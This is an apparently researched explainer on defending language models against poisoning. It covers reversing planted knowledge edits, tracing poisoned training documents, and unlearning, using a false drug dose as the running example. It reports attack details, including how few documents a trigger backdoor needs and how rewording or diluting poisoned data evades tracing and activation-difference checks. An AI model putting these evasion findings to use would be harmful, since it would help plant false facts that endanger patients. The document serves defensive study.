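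AlphaEdit's edits are the hardest to undo because it keeps its changes small, as in the example where the attacker adds 2 to the smaller entry of the matrix. The best results were 81% for GPT2-XL, after dropping about 30% of the components of each altered matrix, and 64% for Llama 3, after dropping about 53%.

Removing more than half of a matrix's components seems likely to damage other abilities, but the published check on abilities doesn't cover this case. Youssef and colleagues compared edited and repaired versions of Llama 3 on six tasks, including judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and answering exam questions. The repaired models did about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less. But these were ROME edits, and the repair removed only 15 components from one matrix. The comparison was also with the edited model, so it shows that the repair did no further harm, but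 not whether it undid any harm from the edit.

The method still works when the model carries many edits. Youssef and colleagues planted 1,000 facts at once and then tried to reverse them all. With MEMIT, the best results were 67% for Mistral, 59% for GPT-J and 47% for Qwen2.5, somewhat lower than for a single edit where the team tested both. With AlphaEdit, they were 81% for GPT2-XL and 63% for Llama 3, about the same as for a single edit. Planting the facts in ten successive batches of 100 made little difference with either editing method.

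These figures measure how many of the 1,000 edits the repair undid. If the attacker made one of them and the company made the other 999, a successful reversal would remove most of the company's corrections along with the false dose.

### Removing one edit and keeping the rest

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo chosen edits while keeping the others. The operator lists the facts to reverse, written as questions, but doesn't need the original model, the right answers or a record of past edits.

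The method assumes that each edit occupies only some of the entries in the large singular components. It splits the edited matrix into a dominant part, made of its largest 256 or 512 components, and a remainder that it leaves untouched. It then multiplies every entry of the dominant singular vectors by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 keeps the entry and a gate near 0 almost removes it:

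$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{res}} + (U_r\odot G_u)\,\Sigma_r\,(V_r\odot G_v)^{\top}$$

Here $W_{\text{res}}$ is the remainder, $U_r$ and $V_r$ contain the dominant singular vectors, $\Sigma_r$ contains their singular values, $G_u$ and $G_v$ are the gates, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. After applying the gates, the method rescales each vector to its original length.

All gates start at 0.9, and training adjusts them to reduce the sum of two losses, each multiplied by a weight that the operator sets.

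The reference loss pulls the answers to the listed questions towards those of a reference model. Since the original model is missing, the reference is the edited model with the whole dominant part removed, which is a bottom-rank approximation with a large $k$. The intervention loss penalises changes to the layer's output at every token of the question except the last token of the subject. ROME and related methods attach a fact to that token, so a change at any other token is more likely to disturb other knowledge.

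The method needs both the intervention loss and the reference loss. In tests on GPT2-XL with ROME edits, the full method kept 74% of the edits it was supposed to keep. Without the intervention loss it kept 23%, and without the rescaling it kept 61%. Without the reference loss, the gates had almost no effect on the model.

The method must fail in the 2×2 example because the largest singular vector has only one nonzero entry. A gate shrinks that entry and the rescaling restores it, so nothing changes. Selective reversal can work only if the attacker's edit and the sound knowledge use different entries of the same vector.

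In the main tests, Jiang and colleagues planted 100 facts in a model and reversed 50 of them. They tested the result with reworded questions and again compared only the next token. Their benchmark was re-editing, in which AlphaEdit writes the reference model's answers back into the edited model. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. In each cell, the first number is the share of the 50 remaining edits for which the model's answer matched its answer before the repair, and the second is the share of the 50 reversed facts for which its answer matched the original model's.

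| Edits and dataset | Dropping the dominant part | Re-editing | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 31% / 79% | 91% / 76% | 84% / 76% |
| ROME, zsRE | 4% / 79% | 86% / 61% | 87% / 73% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 24% / 61% | 77% / 59% | 55% / 59% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 4% / 57% | 47% / 38% | 49% / 47% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 35% / 51% | 79% / 51% | 57% / 50% |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 11% / 44% | 46% / 40% | 49% / 41% |

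Dropping the dominant part destroys most of the edits the operator wants to keep. The other two repairs, re-editing and the gates, keep far more of them. Re-editing preserved more on CounterFact, while the gates did slightly better on zsRE. The second numbers overstate how well all three methods work on CounterFact, because the model already gave the original answer to between 21% and 28% of the reworded questions before any repair. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and some varied by ten points or more.

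Both repairs work less well on the attacker's exact wording than on rewordings of it. After the gates reversed the ROME edits in Llama 3, the original answer came back for 76% of the reworded questions on CounterFact but only 46% of the questions used to plant the facts. On zsRE the figures were 73% and 56%. Adding random noise to the subject's key during training improved these results, but a repair can still look complete in testing and leave the false dose in place for the attacker's phrasing. The operator doesn't know that phrasing, so the test questions should include many wordings.

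If the operator wants to reverse only one edit, as with drug A, re-editing preserves more of the other edits than the gates do. In GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with ROME edits on CounterFact, re-editing preserved 98% to 99% of the other 99 edits, and the gates preserved about 93%. Compared with re-editing, the gates restored the original answer slightly more often in GPT-J and slightly less often in Llama 2.

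With 1,000 edits in the model, both repairs became less reliable, probably because the edits overlap more. The results were worst for MEMIT edits in Llama 3, where re-editing reversed none of the 50 chosen facts on either dataset. The gates reversed 30% of them on CounterFact while keeping only 28% of the other edits, and reversed 2% on zsRE while keeping only 38%. The gates did much better on AlphaEdit edits in GPT2-XL, reversing 80% of the chosen facts on CounterFact and keeping 76% of the other edits.

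The weight on the intervention loss is also hard to set. Jiang and colleagues set it a hundred times higher for zsRE than for CounterFact, and an operator has no clean model to tune it against. The method also trains only on the next token. They justify this by showing that when an edited model is made to begin with the original first token, 37% to 57% of what follows also matches the original. But if an attack changes a dose and the model splits numbers into digits, the first token may be the same before and after the attack, which would leave the gates almost nothing to learn from.

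The operator must also know which facts to reverse. If a classifier raised false alarms, the repair would also move the model's answers about sound facts towards those of the reference model. Jiang and colleagues did not test how such errors affect the repair.

### Editing the fact back

An operator who knows that the right dose is 40 mg could make a second edit from 400 mg back to 40 mg, but the second edit may not cancel out the first.

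Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested whether an edit can be undone cleanly with a procedure they call Round-Edit. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one, changed it back, and compared the edited model with the original. They chose questions with several correct answers, such as the awards a person has received, to see what happened to the correct answers that neither edit mentioned. In their example, both Scranton and America are correct answers for Joe Biden's birthplace.

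The edits nearly always brought back the restored answer, succeeding more than 99% of the time with ROME in GPT-J. But the other correct answers often became less likely than in the unedited model. The table gives the average share of these other answers that lost probability. In most cells, the lower figure is for questions whose correct answers are similar, and the higher figure is for questions whose correct answers differ widely.

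| Editing method | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 74–81% | 96–97% |
| MEND | 88–91% | 88–91% |
| ROME | 67–74% | 67–79% |
| MEMIT | 50–53% | 57–72% |
| MEMIT with three correct answers | 3–5% | 2–4% |

This measure counts any fall in probability, however small, so a repair that changed the probabilities at random would score about 50%. MEMIT's result in GPT2-XL is therefore less alarming than it looks. ROME's figures are well above 50%, and a separate measure found that the probabilities had also shifted relative to each other for every method.

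The last row shows the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, in which the editor writes three correct answers into the model at once. It prevents nearly all of this damage but lowers the success rate in some tests. In GPT-J, on questions with widely differing answers, success fell from 99.7% to 80.3%.

A maximum dose has one correct value, so the effect on drug A may be smaller. But a model can express that value as "40 mg", "40 milligrams" or "two 20 mg tablets", and a correction that strengthens one wording may weaken the others. An operator could include several wordings in the correction, just as Li and colleagues include several answers.

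The planted fact can also remain likely after the correction. In another test, the same team edited the same fact twice in a row and measured how much the second edit reduced the probability of the answer planted by the first. With ROME in GPT-J, that probability fell by 94%. With MEMIT in GPT2-XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one 84% of the time, but the old answer's probability fell by only 32%. If that happened with drug A, the model would usually answer 40 mg, but 400 mg would still be about two thirds as likely as it was before the correction. A system that samples its answers could still occasionally give 400 mg.

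The correction must also state the fact in the same direction as the attack. Li and colleagues edited a model to give Marie a new husband, Jacques, and then edited it to give Jacques a different wife. With ROME and MEMIT, the second edit barely changed the probability of the first claim. An operator who corrects "the maximum dose of drug A" may therefore fail to undo an edit planted as "the drug with a maximum dose of 400 mg".

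Jiang and colleagues found that the success of editing back also depends on the method used. When they wrote the reference answers back into Llama 3 after MEMIT edits, MEMIT restored the original answer for 10% of the facts and AlphaEdit for 59%. AlphaEdit also disturbed the remaining edits far less. After ROME edits to the same model, it preserved 91% of the remaining edits, compared with 72% for ROME. Reusing the attacker's method is therefore not a safe default, even if the operator can identify it.

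Unlike restoring a copy, editing back can't return a model to having no answer. If the attacker injected a dose where the model held none, the operator can write in 40 mg, but this adds a new fact instead of restoring the model's earlier state. An operator who learns only that 400 mg is wrong also has no correct dose to write in. Re-editing towards the reference model doesn't require the operator to supply an answer, but the target is only as good as the reference.

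### Fine-tuning over the edit

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before using it. If fine-tuning erased planted facts, an operator could clean a suspect model without knowing which facts were planted.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* tested how well MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits survive three kinds of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, which may change every weight; LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains small additional matrices; and DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The edits decayed to varying degrees, AlphaEdit's more than MEMIT's. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to remove an edit, and a fine-tuned model may still carry the false dose.

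The study found that fine-tuning only the edited layers removed edits effectively, with a slight loss of performance on the task the model was being trained for. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers damaged more edits than full fine-tuning did. This suggests that a planted answer depends partly on how later layers process it, so it can fail even when the edited matrix is intact. That would be a weak repair for a defender, because the false fact would still be in the weights.

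When an operator repairs a model with LoRA or DoRA and keeps the added matrices in a separate file, the attacker's edited weights are unchanged, and anyone who loads the base model without that file gets the attacker's model. Merging the additions into the weights avoids this, but the merged weights still include the attacker's update.

AlphaEdit's faster decay is useful because its edits are also the hardest to trace and reverse from the weights alone. But weakening an edit doesn't necessarily restore the original fact. Unless the training data mention drug A, fine-tuning doesn't push the model towards 40 mg in particular, and the model may settle on a third figure. Fine-tuning on correct doses would supply the right one, but a single correction does the same with less computation. Fine-tuning makes more sense as an extra precaution for a company that has to do it anyway, followed by tests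 of the critical facts.

Fine-tuning also weakens legitimate edits, so an operator should recheck earlier corrections after each run. It makes later investigation harder too, because the edits are no longer the only difference between the current weights and a clean copy.

### The original fact may still be there

An edit can be reversed without a clean copy because the old fact often remains in the model. Youssef and colleagues recovered 87% of the original answers in GPT2-XL by dropping a single component from the edited matrix, without supplying those answers. This is consistent with the view of Holmov and colleagues that ROME and MEMIT only suppress old facts, and with the conversations in which edited models drifted back to their original answers.

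This helps the defender in the drug A example. If the model learned 40 mg during training and the attacker's edit only suppressed it, reversing the edit can restore the right dose even if the operator has lost the original weights and doesn't know the right figure.

The same property makes corrections less secure. A company that edits its model to replace an outdated dose leaves the old one in the weights, just as the attacker's edit left the correct one. Dropping the top components to remove an attack would then also restore the outdated dose. Editing 400 mg back to 40 mg may likewise hide the planted figure without erasing it, as the MEMIT result in GPT2-XL suggests, and later fine-tuning could weaken the correction. No experiment described here measured whether the planted answer then returns, so an operator who relies on a correction should ask the model for the dose again after every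 later change.

A recovered answer also isn't proof of what the model had learned before the attack. Even at the best setting, Qwen2.5 gave an answer that was neither planted nor original for 11% of the facts, and GPT-J did so for 18%. If the model had no dose for drug A before the attack, removing the edit produces only a guess. The operator can't tell a guess from a recovered fact by looking at the answer, so a pharmacist still has to check the dose.

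## How is poisoned training data traced after a model has learned from it?

Tracing poisoned training data means searching millions or billions of documents for perhaps a few hundred. An investigator who has the full training data can often find one of the documents behind a false answer, but finding all of them is much harder, especially if the attacker worded each one differently. Without the data, an investigator can sometimes work out the topic of the attacker's documents but seldom the exact claim.

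### How few documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, adding a hundred times more clean examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

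The planted behaviour was a response to a trigger, not a false fact, which probably affects the number of documents needed. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document contradicts the planted response, whereas a false dose competes with every document that gives the right one. An attacker would therefore probably need more documents to change the dose of a famous drug than to change that of drug A, which few pages mention. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

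The training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). If 250 of them were poisoned, that would be about one in 13 million. Reading all the documents at one per second, without a break, would take about a hundred years.

Some planted text never reaches the model because developers filter the data they collect from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for checking whether text planted on web pages remains after crawling, extraction and filtering. An investigator should therefore search the filtered dataset used to train the model.

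### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues came closer to the drug A case in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They planted AI-written false medical claims in the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the team's hospital, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. That is about six times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter models. Models poisoned this way could compromise patient safety, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of the study by the US health agency AHRQ.

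The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not reveal which models were poisoned, so a developer who relied on those scores would have released one of them. The attack probably went undetected because a benchmark samples medical knowledge broadly, and an attack on a few topics hardly changes the total score.

The team also built a check that compares the claims in a model's answers with a knowledge graph of established medical relationships, without needing access to the model's weights. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content in near-real time. That figure doesn't measure how many sound answers the check would also flag. It is also an average over many claims. For one planted dose, the check would probably catch nearly every repetition or none, depending on whether the graph contains drug A's maximum dose. The check could shorten the nine days before anyone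 notices the error, but it doesn't identify the documents that caused it.

### Estimating what one document did

The most direct way to find out whether a document caused a wrong answer is to remove it, retrain the model and ask the question again. Retraining for every document isn't feasible, so researchers use training-data attribution to estimate the effect of removing each one. Most attribution methods derive from the influence function, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

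Let $q$ be the reported question with its wrong answer, $d$ a training document, $n$ the number of documents and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a low loss on $q$ means that the model readily gives the wrong answer. If the developer removed $d$ and retrained, the loss on $q$ would change by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\;\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(d)$$

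The calculation runs from right to left:

1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(d)$ is a list with one number per weight. It shows which way the document pulls each weight, and how hard.
2. The Hessian $H$ describes how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into the distance the weights would move if the document disappeared.
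3. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(q)$ converts that movement into a change in the loss on the wrong answer.

A large positive result means the model would be less likely to say "400 mg" without the document, so the document is suspect.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is its answer for drug A's dose, and training with squared error sets it to the average of ten documents. Nine documents give 40 mg and the poisoned one gives 400 mg, so the model answers 76 mg. The first two steps estimate that the answer would fall to 43.6 mg if the poisoned document were removed, and rise to 79.6 mg if one of the sound documents were removed instead. Retraining would give 40 mg and 80 mg, so the estimates are slightly off, but they identify the poisoned document without retraining.

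For a large model, the calculation takes a great deal of computation. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Each document's gradient also has one entry per weight. Researchers therefore use approximations. EK-FAC, a widely used method, treats the layers separately, and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients.

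Even then, the investigator needs a gradient for every candidate document. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues computed these for an 8-billion-parameter model and 365 million passages in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the data. OLMo 2's training data has about 29 times as many tokens as theirs, and Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable at that scale.

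### Δ-Influence: changing the wrong answer and looking again

Influence scores from a real network are often misleading, because its behaviour is far less regular than the one-weight model's. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) make these scores more useful by measuring how each one changes when they alter a wrong output. They worked with image classifiers, where the output is an image paired with the wrong label the model gave it. The investigator needs only one such case to start and doesn't need to know what kind of attack it was.

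The method scores every training image by its influence on the wrong output. It then gives the misclassified image a random label, or blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the scores again. After repeating this with several alterations, it flags the training images whose scores dropped sharply nearly every time. Poisoned images taught the model to connect that kind of image with the wrong label, so breaking the connection removes most of their influence. The scores of clean images tend to change less and in no consistent direction.

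Li and colleagues tested this method on two collections of 50,000 small training images, with three attacks on each and between 125 and 500 poisoned images per attack. They compared it with five other detection methods. The table shows each method's lowest and highest results across the six combinations of collection and attack.

| Method | How it picks out poisoned images | Poisoned images found | Flagged images that were poisoned |
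|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Unusual activations within a class | 35–97% | 0.3–3.6% |
| Activation clustering | Activations that split a class into two groups | 55–100% | 0.3–2.2% |
| Frequency analysis | Patterns typical of hidden triggers | 2–94% | 0.1–10.2% |
| TRAK | Influence on the wrong output | 48–100% | 0.2–1.9% |
| EK-FAC | Influence on the wrong output | 17–100% | 0.4–3.2% |
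| Δ-Influence | Change in influence after altering the output | 19–100% | 2.1–37.3% |

They then retrained each model without the flagged images and counted the repair as a success if the attack worked less than 5% of the time. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases. The next best methods, activation clustering and EK-FAC, each succeeded in three.

In one case, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the images poisoned by the Witches' Brew attack, yet removing them stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 81% instead left the attack working every time. The attack evidently depended on a few of its images, so the share of poisoned data found can be a poor guide to whether a repair will work. But for the frequency trigger, which hides a faint pattern across the whole image, the repair had to remove nearly every poisoned image.

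False alarms are the main weakness. Against the frequency trigger in the larger of the two label sets, Δ-Influence found all 125 poisoned images but also flagged about 4,200 clean ones, or 8% of the data, so only 2.9% of the flagged images were poisoned. Losing 8% of a training set may do little harm, but 8% of OLMo 2's documents would be more than 250 million, far too many to review. Collecting more wrong outputs helps. In a test on larger images, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five.

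An investigator could try the same idea on a language model by comparing each document's influence on "400 mg" with its influence on random doses. Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers with fixed sets of labels, so their results don't show whether this would work.

### Matching the answer against the training text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the wrong answer's words. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to do this for the OLMo models. It sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can find any phrase in a few steps. It then finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those that are long or unusually worded, and shows up to ten documents containing each one. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens took 4.5 seconds on a machine without graphics processors, although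 the index needed 40 TB of fast storage.

The speed makes OLMoTrace a good first step. If the model outputs "the maximum daily dose of drug A is 400 mg" and a poisoned document contains the same sentence, the investigator will see the document almost at once, often with the address of the web page it came from. But the default settings suit curious users better than investigators. The tool keeps one stretch of text for every 20 tokens of the answer, so it may keep only one from a one-sentence answer. If 250 documents contain the same sentence, it shows ten at random, and an investigator would need to query the underlying index to find them all.

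A match also doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against this inference because the model may have learned the claim from text that words it differently. A document that quotes "400 mg" to warn against it would match too.

Rewording can defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many unrelated files shared. An attacker would get a similar effect by asking a language model to write 250 different articles about drug A, although most of them would have to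 contain the drug's name and "400 mg".

### How well attribution finds planted facts

Two recent benchmarks measure whether attribution methods can find the documents behind a planted fact. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in training documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the documents made a coherent false claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Recall is the share of supporting documents ranked in the top 50. A rank score of 1 means that a supporting document always came first.

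| Method | What it compares | Recall | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keywords, with more weight on rare ones | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Representation similarity | The model's activations | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Gradient similarity | Directions of the gradients | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| LESS | Directions of compressed gradients | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Gradient product | Gradients, including their size | 0.23 | 0.30 |

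The best methods nearly always ranked a supporting document at or near the top, but they left more than a third of the other supporting documents out of the top 50. Finding one is still useful because the investigator can then check everything else from the same source, as with a poisoned index, and search for other pages with the same claim. Jiao and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or another influence method at this size because neither scaled to 8 billion parameters.

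Yu and colleagues tested how well tracing methods work when an attacker spreads one fact over many documents. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the training documents were the only possible source. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 documents with different wording and examples. They counted how many of a fact's $N$ documents each method ranked in its top $N$.

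TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 35% throughout. TRAK found almost nothing when the data also included documents that resembled the test question but described an irrelevant function. On a second task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method got above 32%.

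The influence formula itself suggests one reason. It estimates the effect of removing a single document, but if 49 others state the same false dose, removing one changes very little. Yu and colleagues found a different cause, which is easier to fix. Only a few tokens in a poisoned document carry the false fact, and averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual loss makes this worse by shrinking the gradient of any token that the model already predicts well:

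$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. If the model has learned the false dose so well that it predicts "400" with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% as large as the gradient of the log-odds loss, which compares the token's probability with that of all other tokens combined. With the usual gradient, a false fact therefore becomes harder to trace as the model learns it better.

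The team therefore switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, this raised the share of relevant documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

They also checked whether the documents they found had caused the answers, using a test described in *TRAK* that keeps only questions a model answers correctly after fine-tuning on a set of abstracts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. With TRAK's ranking, accuracy fell by 8% before the change to the loss and by 40% after it. With EK-FAC's ranking, it fell by 30% before both changes and by 46% after them. The improved rankings were better at finding documents that affected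 the answers, but the model could still answer many of the questions without those documents.

These tests used a few thousand documents and answers one token long. A real investigation involves billions of documents, and an answer such as "400 mg" usually takes several tokens. Even at this small scale, the team's main experiments, which covered many methods and datasets, took about 2,400 GPU hours.

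Keyword search did well in Yu and colleagues' tests, including those with 50 documents per fact, but badly in *DATE-LM*. This is probably because each invented function had a unique name that appeared in every relevant document, while Jiao and colleagues had deliberately removed much of the overlap in wording. Drug A is closer to the invented functions, because a document can hardly teach its dose without naming it. The investigator could therefore collect every document that mentions the drug under any of its names and have a language model pick out those with a wrong dose. For an obscure drug, there may be only a few thousand documents to check. Attribution would then help to decide which of the documents with a wrong dose had influenced the model.

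Representation similarity also did well in *DATE-LM* but badly in Yu and colleagues' tests, so relying on a single method can mislead. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. A company that wants to blame a particular data supplier for the false dose should show that different kinds of method agree.

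### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A company may download a fine-tuned model whose training data is unpublished. If the base model it was tuned from is available, the company can compare the two models' weights, as in *Watch the Weights*, or their activations, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues did in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

Researchers ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random texts, subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences across the texts at each of the first five tokens. These differences reflected the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the difference translated into "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science". Adding the difference back to the model's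 activations made it write text that resembled its training data.

The team gave these activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Twenty of the models held planted false facts. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of 91% of the models using five prompts. Without the activation results, it identified 39% using 50 prompts. It identified specific details less often, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them. For a false-fact model, naming the topic earned only 2 out of 5. In the drug A example, an investigator might therefore learn that somebody had trained the model on drug doses, but not that the false dose was 400 mg.

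The traces fade when the training data is more varied. Minder and colleagues think they arise because every document shares a theme, which the model then constantly encodes. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers, GPT-5 no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. Mixing the data also made the smallest Llama model they tested learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two models much less. An attacker who hides 250 documents among 100,000 legitimate ones has already diluted them 400 to one, so the comparison would probably reveal only the legitimate topic.

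### Who can run each search

Most people affected by a poisoned model can't trace the poison themselves, because few developers publish their training data.

| Method | What it needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers against verified facts | The answers and a list of facts | Anyone, including customers of a closed model |
| Comparing activations | The weights of the fine-tuned model and its base | Anyone, if both models are open |
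| Keyword search and text matching | The full training data and an index of it | The developer, or anyone if the data is public, as for OLMo |
| Influence functions | The full training data, the weights and a gradient for each document | The developer, or a well-funded outsider if both are public |
| Methods that follow training over time | All of these, plus copies of the weights saved during training | The developer, if it kept the copies |

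A company that fine-tuned an open model on its own data is in a better position than the table suggests, because it can query the base model for drug A's maximum dose. If the base model outputs 40 mg, the false dose probably came from the company's fine-tuning data, which the company can search. If the base model also outputs 400 mg, the poison was there before the company downloaded the model, and only someone with the base model's training data can trace it.

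A developer who saved copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, can ask each one the same question to see when the answer changed. This narrows the search if the poisoned documents arrived together, for example in one supplier's batch, but helps less if they were scattered at random. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a model picked up the planted behaviour once it had read a certain number of poisoned documents. A change between two checkpoints therefore shows when the model had read enough of them, and many of the documents will lie earlier in the data.

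## Can unlearning take the place of retraining?

Unlearning can't yet reliably replace retraining for language models. Retraining often fails too, because it works only if the developer has found nearly all the poisoned data. In image classifiers, some unlearning methods remove a planted behaviour that full retraining leaves in place, but they fail on other kinds of corruption. The computation needed for a repair also depends on where the poisoned documents appear in the training data.

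### What full retraining gives and what it costs

Researchers usually judge unlearning against a model retrained from scratch without the poisoned documents, because the attacker never influenced that model. Retraining also restores the right answer, because the new model can learn 40 mg from the sound documents about drug A that are still in the data.

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU hours on 2,048 processors, or about 57 days. At the company's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If 50 people a day kept asking for drug A's maximum dose during those 57 days, the old model could give another 2,850 wrong answers unless the operator filtered them.

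Retraining after a fine-tuning attack is much cheaper, because the developer can go back to the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

### When some of the poison is still in the data

A developer who finds only some of the poisoned documents, deletes them and retrains on the rest will still be training on the ones they missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

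In one attack, they added a small white patch to the corner of 500 images, 1% of the data, and relabelled those images as class zero. The trained model then classified any image with the patch as class zero. In the other attack, they swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each repair method a random sample of 10% to 100% of the manipulated images as the deletion set.

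Retraining against the white patch brought no improvement until the deletion set held at least 80% of the poisoned images. When fewer than 400 of the 500 were removed, the remaining hundred or more were enough for the new model to learn the same response to the patch. The pattern was similar when the team poisoned only 100 images. Retraining against the swapped labels improved steadily as the deletion set grew.

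For a language model, the number of poisoned documents left in the data may matter more than the share removed. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour and 100 were not. If documents that teach a false claim worked the same way, a developer facing 250 of them would have to find about 150, or 60%, before retraining helped. With 1,000, the developer would have to find about 900, or 90%.

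The success of unlearning also depends on which documents the developer finds. Goel and colleagues assumed a random sample, like one from an audit of part of the data. A tracing method such as Δ-Influence looks for the examples that most influenced the wrong output, so removing what it finds may help more than removing a random sample of the same size.

### Dampening the weights that carry the poison

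Many unlearning methods continue to train the model on the remaining data, so they learn the undiscovered poison again. Selective Synaptic Dampening avoids this because it does no training. It looks for weights that matter far more for the deletion set than for the training data as a whole, and shrinks them:

1. Measure how sensitive the model's loss on the deletion set is to each weight $\theta_i$, using the squared gradient averaged over the examples. Call this importance $I_{f,i}$.
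2. Measure the same thing over the whole training set, and call it $I_{D,i}$.
3. If $I_{f,i}$ is more than $\alpha$ times as large as $I_{D,i}$, multiply the weight by

$$\beta_i=\min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_{D,i}}{I_{f,i}},\ 1\right)$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, which decides how many weights change, and $\lambda$, which decides how much they shrink.

Suppose a weight has an importance of 1 for every image with the white patch and 0 for every clean image. The deletion set contains only patched images, so the weight's average importance over that set is $I_{f,i}=1$. If 500 of the 50,000 training images are patched, its average over the whole training set is 0.01. The ratio of the two averages is 100, so with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both set to 10, the weight shrinks to a tenth of its value. The 450 undiscovered patched images raise the average over the training set, but not by enough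 to stop the method from shrinking the weight. The average over the deletion set is 1 whether that set holds 50 patched images or all 500, which helps to explain why the method can work when few of them have been found.

In tests by Goel and colleagues, the method removed the effect of the white patch even when the deletion set contained only 10% of the poisoned images. But the model's accuracy on clean images fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, while the other methods left it almost unchanged.

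The method brought no improvement against the swapped labels. The team compared the importance ratios in the two attacks and found a few weights with ratios as high as 800 for the white patch, but none above 200 for the swapped labels. The confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many weights that the model also needs to recognise the two animals.

Methods that push a model away from its wrong answer have a different weakness, which is that they don't supply the right one. Goel and colleagues also poisoned a classifier that decides from tissue scans whether cancer has spread. Scrub, which trains the model to diverge from its earlier output on the deletion set, did well there even with small deletion sets, because a scan has only two possible labels and rejecting one leaves the other. A dose has many possible values, so a model pushed away from 400 mg could end up at 4 mg or 30 mg as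 easily as at the correct 40 mg.

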